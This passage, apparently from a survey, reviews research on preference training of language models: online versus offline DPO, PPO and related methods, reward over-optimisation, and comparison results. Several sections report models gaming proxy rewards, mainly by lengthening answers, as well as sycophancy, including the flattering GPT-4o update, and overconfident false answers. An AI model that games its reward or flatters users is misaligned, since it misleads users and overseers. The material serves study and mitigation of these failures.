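They also tested a compromise called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh answers, which need no labels. With Pythia-2.8B trained to summarise Reddit posts and GPT-4 as judge, DPO had a win rate of 44.4% and a KL divergence of 69, while HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49. On Llama 3 8B, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 30.7%. Fresh answers therefore help even when they are used only to measure drift. PPO still had a higher win rate on the summaries in earlier work, so drift explains only part of its advantage over DPO.

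### The same comparisons with fresh or fixed answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, replaced human judges, both to relabel four public datasets and to judge the trained policies. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, learned from those pairs and then labelled the policy's fresh answers.

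At the same KL divergence, online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers tried many settings offline and only one online, so tuning does not explain the online advantage.

They then tested whether online training did better only because it covered more varied answers. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on those pairs in random order. In the original order, the same updates would have produced the same policy. In random order, the new policy did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way, except on data from Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance. An answer is evidently most useful for training around the time the policy is likely to write it.

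The table shows their tests of four other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rate only slightly above the SFT model's |
| Offline policies rank answers inaccurately | Compare their ranking accuracy with their win rates | Little correlation |
| The loss also pushes answers down | Fine-tune only on the preferred answer in each pair | Gap remained, except on the Chatbot Arena data |
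| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

How much the order of the data matters, however, depends partly on the loss. In fine-tuning only on preferred answers, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The shuffled data also did better with larger policies. Order may therefore matter more when a fairly small model is trained with a loss such as IPO.

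Tang and colleagues also looked for ways to improve fixed datasets. Pairs worked best when the SFT model had written at least one of the two answers. Increasing the difference in quality between the answers did not help if both came from later policies. This supports collecting comparisons on answers from the model about to be trained, as an easy way to improve offline training.

### When fresh answers matter most

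Fresh answers should matter less if the starting model already gives good ones often. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. In one task, shorter answers were better, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the starting model produced often.

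In one experiment, researchers varied how many answers the policy wrote before training on them, while keeping each update's batch at 64. With 64 answers, every update used fresh data. With 256, the last updates used answers from a policy several updates old. Fresher data made PPO learn faster and reach a better reward when the best answers were short, but made hardly any difference when they were average in length. In a more realistic test with Pythia-1.4B and a model of human preferences, fresher data also improved the results of two other algorithms.

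PPO could nevertheless reuse answers. Eight updates on the same answers worked about as well as one, probably thanks to PPO's clipping.

Tajwar and colleagues then tested the effect of pushing down bad answers separately from that of fresh sampling. They compared offline DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, neither of which used fresh data. DPO did much better when the best answers were rare, and the two methods performed similarly when those answers were common. This shows that part of DPO's strength comes from its use of rejected answers, which does not depend on fresh sampling. Online DPO, which combines fresh answers with a push against bad ones, beat both offline DPO and PPO on the tasks where the best answers were rare, though the researchers caution that it will not always beat PPO.

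### Online DPO without a trained reward model

Online training does not require a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In online AI feedback (OAIF), which Shangmin Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, the current policy generates two answers and another language model picks the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* explains that the resulting pair can be used in the loss of DPO, IPO or a related method called SLiC. The judging model replaces both the human labellers and the reward model, but the developer has to run it throughout training.

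A choice between two answers does not show how much better one is. He, Zhao and colleagues (*Direct Advantage Regression*, 2025) instead ask the AI judge for scores and use them to weight ordinary fine-tuning on the policy's answers. They report that the scores agreed with human judgements more often than the AI's choices did, and that their method outperformed both OAIF and online RLHF. Again, the model learns from fresh answers without reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

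### How fresh do the answers need to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the training answers receives the policy's latest parameters. In offline DPO, it kept the starting parameters throughout. In online DPO, it received new ones after every update, and in what they call semi-online DPO, only after several updates. They compared these versions with online GRPO, starting every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

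The researchers trained separate models for maths and chat. For maths, a program checked the final answers. For chat, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and results on two chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

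| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO helped, but training on fresher answers helped considerably more. The offline and online versions used the same loss and source of labels, so the difference comes from how fresh the answers were. When both trained online, DPO and GRPO were about equally good, though GRPO was slightly behind in maths, well behind on AlpacaEval 2 and ahead on Arena-Hard.

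The answers did not always have to come from the latest policy either. In maths, sending new parameters to the machines writing answers only every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as fully online training. On the chat task, the same interval made training unstable, partly because the model went through all 1,000 prompts every 32 updates. Where longer intervals work, they save time, because many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

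With online DPO, maths answers sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell, especially when the reference model stayed frozen. Updating the reference model along with the model that writes the answers reduced this risk. Chat answers tended to grow longer because the reward model favoured length, so the researchers used a length-corrected reward to choose which version of each model to keep. They tested only one starting model.

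### If a reward model adds no information, why does it help?

In maths, checking a fresh answer gives new information about it. In RLHF on human preferences, a reward model trained on the original comparisons scores the fresh answers instead. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) highlights a puzzle about this setup. By the data processing inequality, passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose or distort information about human preferences but never add any. Sampling more answers does not add any either, because no person judges them.

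A common argument for online training comes from robotics, where a robot must experience its own mistakes to learn how to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, which normally can't delete a token they have written. They also prove a version of the equivalence between RLHF and DPO that holds for any number of comparisons, provided the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

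They nevertheless found a clear difference in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss with the same settings online and offline. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO won more often than offline DPO after the same number of updates. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as that policy.

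Several explanations for the difference did not fit. Both versions used the same penalty for drift, so a better penalty could not account for the whole difference. Adding enough prompts to nearly triple the training data barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples did not help simply by making the optimum easier to find. Online DPO still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own answers, so the reward model did not need varied data.

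A separate reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because judging answers is often simpler than writing them. In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that produces routes must learn which way to turn at every point. Even if the two models are the same size, training may find the simpler rule from fewer examples. Online training then searches for a policy that does well under that rule, whereas offline DPO has to learn the more complex policy directly from the comparisons.

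This explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this in two ways.

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing far simpler. Online DPO improved the win rate of the offline policy by only about one percentage point.
- They replaced the usual preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging a summary by this measure requires knowing the human one, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the offline policy had not reached its limit.

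They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as larger reward models did, which suggests that judging ordinary summaries is fairly simple.

These tests support the explanation but do not rule out others. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and Song and colleagues' theory would also predict a smaller difference. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have failed because it could not predict the human summaries. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with enough comparisons, but it stayed at 10 to 12 points when the researchers varied the dataset's size. They suggest that even the full dataset was too small to show the effect.

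The earlier Hamiltonian cycle experiment also counts against a strict version of the argument, because the implicit reward stayed accurate even though the writing task was hard. The implicit reward's dependence on exact wording may matter more than the difficulty of the task. Either way, a separate reward model can learn a more reliable ranking from the same comparisons, and online training lets the policy benefit from it, as the repeated rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B showed.

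### Learning from other models' answers

Some of the best results with fixed datasets use answers that the policy did not write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are worse than its own.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers and went far beyond either one.

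The researchers then applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT. The usual Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from strong models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers instead used no judge, and took answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as chosen and those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected. This raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the usual data raised it to 63.0. The larger Qwen model averaged only 57.5.

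They also built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Increasing the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers improved results up to a gap of about 0.55 points, after which the benefit levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that these rejected answers were so good that training against them discouraged useful behaviour.

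These results show that a model can improve a lot without fresh answers, or even answers of its own. They also limit Tang and colleagues' advice to stay close to the starting model, since Qwen answers worked well for a Llama model. But the experiments did not include online training from the same starting point, so they do not show whether fresh answers would have helped more. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO also produced large gains, but online DPO produced larger ones.

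### Which pairs to label

When people provide the labels, fully online training is rarely practical, because the policy would have to wait for them after every update. A developer can still choose carefully which answers people label. *ActiveDPO* (2025) studies how to make this choice with a fixed number of labels. Given a large set of unlabelled answer pairs, it aims to choose the k pairs whose labels will lead DPO to the best policy, as measured by the win rate and reward of the trained model's answers.

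*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) starts from the fact that generating an answer costs much less than having a person compare two. If the starting model writes ten answers to a prompt instead of two, there are 45 possible pairs instead of one, and the developer can pay for labels on only the most useful ones.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative when the two answers are evenly matched. One label provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between their scores, where p is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even match but only about 0.05 when one answer wins 95% of the time. Han and colleagues also consider which score differences matter most for the final policy. Even a pair with an uncertain label is of little use if the label hardly affects what the policy should write.

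They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through the same quantity. A developer can therefore choose pairs to minimise that quantity before collecting any labels. In experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, this produced better policies than common ways of choosing pairs did with the same number of labels. The method needs only one batch of labels, and all the answers come from the model about to be trained, so they are at least fresh when training begins.

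## What goes wrong when preference training is pushed too far

Preference training raises a proxy score, which stands in for what people want. Early in training, answers usually improve as this score rises. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

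### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores, which they called "gold" scores, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

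The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold curves, with d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Halving β to 0.1 doubles both the peak score and the d at which it occurs.

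Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, which is good evidence that it does more than fit the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the model grew. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data brought an improvement that four passes over the same data did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller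 one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More surprisingly, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. A policy trained with the penalty stopped at a lower KL divergence, but its gold score was the same as that of an unpenalised policy at that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Why quality falls

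Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in the gold score, so selecting for high proxy scores improves the answers by less than the proxy score rises, but never makes them worse.

Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any the judges saw, and the rule no longer holds at those lengths.

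The experiment probably understates the problem. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they may share errors that a person would notice. The set-up also leaves out cases where judges choose something other than what people want, such as an answer that only looks correct.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no reward model to exploit, which might protect it from over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of the KL weight β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

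With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β often performed best after only a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO, which penalises a gap beyond its target, degraded less than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the result is stronger evidence for the curves' general shape than for the exact formula.

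DPO can be over-optimized because it still estimates a reward from limited data, even though it stores the estimate in the policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that RLHF and DPO both make the mistake of treating the estimated reward as exact. If one answer has a high but very uncertain estimate and another has a slightly lower but reliable one, both methods favour the first. The paper proposes a more cautious version of DPO that accounts for the uncertainty.

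DPO's loss also allows unjudged answers to become more likely, as in the earlier example where the data compared only A and B. Rafailov and colleagues show that this can happen when two judges disagree about A and B. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a policy that splits its probability equally between them has the same loss as one that nearly always gives a third answer.

In a small artificial task, a network chose among three actions at each step and trained on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

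### Longer answers

Length is the best-measured way a policy exploits its reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: questions answered with web sources (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and artificial dialogues (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

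They also trained policies with PPO on a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. Separately, they took eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The win rates below are against the SFT model, with other language models simulating human judges.

| Dataset | Tokens per answer, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate: ordinary PPO | PPO on length only | Longest of eight |
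|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The share of the gain that didn't come from length was higher on Stack Exchange, possibly in part because answers there were already close to the maximum length before PPO.

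The length-only policies did about as well as those trained on a learned reward model, so beating the SFT model is weak evidence that the reward model captured much about quality. But length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices, because on WebGPT the length-only policy wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and won more often. Its win rate fell from 56% to 53% without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description.

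The researchers tried several ways to stop answers from growing longer, including strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length directly and leaving long answers out of the updates. These methods often produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but they also lowered the reward, and in some runs the model stopped learning. The reward models were the main cause of the growth. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had evidently learned little else from this dataset.

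DPO also lengthens answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that answers kept growing throughout DPO training although the win rate stopped improving. When Rafailov and colleagues later added that paper's length penalty to their runs, the model still over-optimised, and the penalty may even have made this worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO exploits. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features.

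Part of the effect comes from DPO's loss rather than from the judges. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that the loss is sensitive to answer length and modifies how the loss counts the likelihood of long answers. The resulting models wrote answers 10 to 40% shorter and scored better than models trained with existing methods. SimPO addresses the same problem by averaging an answer's log-likelihood over its tokens.

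### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can also reduce the probability of the answers that judges chose. In the three-answer example, suppose training uses only comparisons in which B beat A, with β = 1. The table shows two policies that training might reach from the reference model.

| Policy | A | B | C | Implicit reward gap, B minus A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.69 |
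| B gains from A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| C gains from both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 0.22 |

The loss is the same for both because it depends only on the gap. In the last row, B has become less likely, but A has lost even more. C now has 70% of the probability, although nobody judged it. This effect is called likelihood displacement. It happens to help here because C is the best answer, but the loss would be just as low if C were dangerous nonsense.

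In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign when the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, each on a single prompt that called for a one-token answer agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst stage of training, averaged over ten runs, and much of it went to "Yes". When the two tokens had opposite meanings, such as "Yes" and "No", the probability mostly went to other spellings of the chosen token.

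This happens because a network cannot adjust each answer separately. It scores a token by comparing the hidden state with a list of numbers for that token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. In a much simplified example, each token has one number on a scale from disagreement to agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The only way to raise "No" relative to "Never" is to move the hidden state towards agreement, which favours "Yes" most. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a shift of one unit changes them to 0.02, 0.51 and 0.47.

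### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judging model marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a separate reward model chose the better refusal in each.

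DPO reduced refusals when it was meant to increase them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals became similarly rare on new prompts. Each model was trained on answers it had generated itself before training, so using a model's own answers doesn't prevent the problem.

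To find the pairs responsible, the researchers developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's hidden states over all positions in each answer, which gives one vector for the chosen answer, S⁺, and one for the rejected answer, S⁻:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If S⁺ is (2, 1) and S⁻ is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If S⁻ is (−1, 2) instead, the score is 0 − 5 = −5. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement.

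The researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

They compared three remedies in the refusal experiment.

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate.
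- Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the probability of the chosen answer, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less.
- Training on answers from many different models, labelled by people, avoided displacement altogether.

Filtering meant discarding most of the data, because displacement returned when the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs. Developers would have less to discard if they collected pairs with clearly different answers from the start.

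The chosen answers can lose probability even while the policy improves. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference model has often had SFT on those answers, so any move away from it tends to make them less likely on average. In their summarisation runs, quality improved at first as the chosen answers lost probability, and declined only later. To tell whether a fall is harmful, a developer has to check which answers are gaining probability.

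### Learned flattery

The failures described so far arise because the training signal leaves out something the judges care about. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, can arise even when the signal matches the judges' preferences exactly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one.

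Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong tendency. Suppose agreeable answers win 55% of comparisons against equally good answers that disagree. Under Bradley–Terry, this is a score difference of 0.2. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β), which is 1.2 at β = 1 but 7.4 at β = 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification formally. It proposes a correction that prevents training from increasing agreement and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

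Recent evidence narrows the claim that people reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three comparison datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree seems to depend on the subject, the user and the instructions given to the judges.

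Tests of sycophancy can also mislead. They often count how many times a model changes its answer after a user objects, which depends partly on how firmly the model held that answer. Suppose an objection always shifts the log odds by 2 towards the user's view. A model that starts with log odds of 3 in favour of its answer will keep it, while one that starts at 1 will switch, though both moved by the same amount. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured firmness and shift separately in 13 base and post-trained models, and found that post-training changed firmness far more than the size of the shift. Some of the disagreement over whether RLHF causes sycophancy may therefore come from how researchers measured it.

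### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy came from a change in reward signals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company called this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little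 thought to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

This is the company's explanation after the fact, not a controlled experiment, but it shows a risk of combining rewards. Even an informative new signal can cause harm by diluting an older one. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

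### Confident false answers

Preference training may also make a model overconfident. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF make them less so, even when accuracy improves. It also attributes the problem partly to benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

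Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. In five families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the base versions made 38 to 104 confident errors, and the chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many.

To find out which training stage was responsible, the researchers tested the published versions of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from each stage. The last column is calculated from their figures.

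| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors became more than thirteen times as common, but much of this increase reflects greater confidence overall, since confident correct answers also multiplied. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, and the largest relative increase came from SFT. Each stage used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO's loss.

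The effect was much smaller in a controlled experiment. One pass of DPO on the chat version of Mistral-7B, using 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, raised confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,641. SimPO raised them to 1,687 and lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 45.4%. DPO made a large difference only after many passes. Eight passes raised confident errors to 2,409, but the Zephyr experiments used only one to three. The experiment's dataset was also small, so a single pass over a full one might do more damage.

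Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a proof that DPO's push to widen the gap between two answers never reaches zero. This holds when a pair's labels all favor the same answer, but when judges disagree, the push stops at a finite gap. The proof also covers only the pairs in the training data, whereas the factual questions were new to the model. A wide gap between two answers also does not make either of them likely, as the three-answer example shows. The paper's results fit the theory only partly. Between the eighth and tenth passes, the model's preference for its top first token kept growing, but confident errors fell to 2,137. RLVR increased confident errors too, although it doesn't use DPO's loss.

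Some of the counts are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, the Qwen3-8B base model made 50 confident errors and the chat version made 1,768. In a separate test of the effect of chat formatting, the same two models made 92 and 924 on the same questions. The chat version made more confident errors both times, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Other experiments find that preference training harms calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data with different methods. The model remained well calibrated after SFT but not after reinforcement learning or DPO. However, for maths and trivia, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was an empty string, unlike in ordinary preference data. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to check its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards, though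 its accuracy had improved.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues cap the gap, so a pair stops affecting training once it reaches the cap. The cap is lower when the reference model is uncertain about the prompt. After ten passes, this reduced confident errors from 2,137 to 1,480 and kept accuracy at 47.6%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary DPO. After one pass, the benefit was small. IPO's target gap is a similar idea.

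### Detecting and correcting the failures

RLHF gives developers more to inspect during training. They can read the policy's latest answers next to their scores, track length and KL divergence, and adjust the reward model or the weights on different signals if something goes wrong. But the reward keeps rising during over-optimisation, so developers can't rely on it to detect the problem. They need an independent check, such as new human judgements or a reward model that the policy has not trained against.

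Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers can also correct the reward model, as in Anthropic's weekly rounds. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add β × d × log k to the gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, but did not test this.

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a DPO model's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking pairs, so these measurements are weak guides to quality. Developers can detect displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen answers, by recording that probability, but they have to sample from the policy to find out which answers became more likely. Since quality can peak well before the end of the first pass through the data, they also need to save and test several versions during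 training. To correct a fault, they can filter the pairs, add an SFT term to the loss, raise β or stop earlier. DPO has no separate reward model to adjust, so correcting faulty judgements usually means changing the data.

SimPO requires the same checks, and developers have to keep a copy of the starting model if they want to measure the KL divergence.

None of these measurements will reveal a fault that the evaluation shares with the reward. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline tests did not catch GPT-4o's sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the new version seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it.

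## Which method scores higher in direct comparisons?

No method scores highest in every comparison. In two studies from 2024, well-tuned PPO scored slightly higher than DPO on most tests and much higher on code. When researchers who did not develop SimPO compare it with DPO using suitable settings, the two usually score within about two points of each other, and either can lead. Changing the comparison data or the starting model often moves the scores by more than that.

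### Tuned PPO against DPO

In early 2024, DPO models held many of the top places on academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether better settings for PPO would change the benchmark results.

Three changes improved PPO: rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of freezing it. The effect was large on APPS, a set of programming problems. After SFT, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs passed all the tests. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%, which on its own would suggest that PPO makes a model worse. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, adding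 larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and adding the moving reference model raised it to 44.4%.

The researchers then compared tuned PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers and a reward model or a set of tests labels them. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama 34B for code. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, tries them on public tests and submits ten for hidden tests.

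| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness relative to an existing model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

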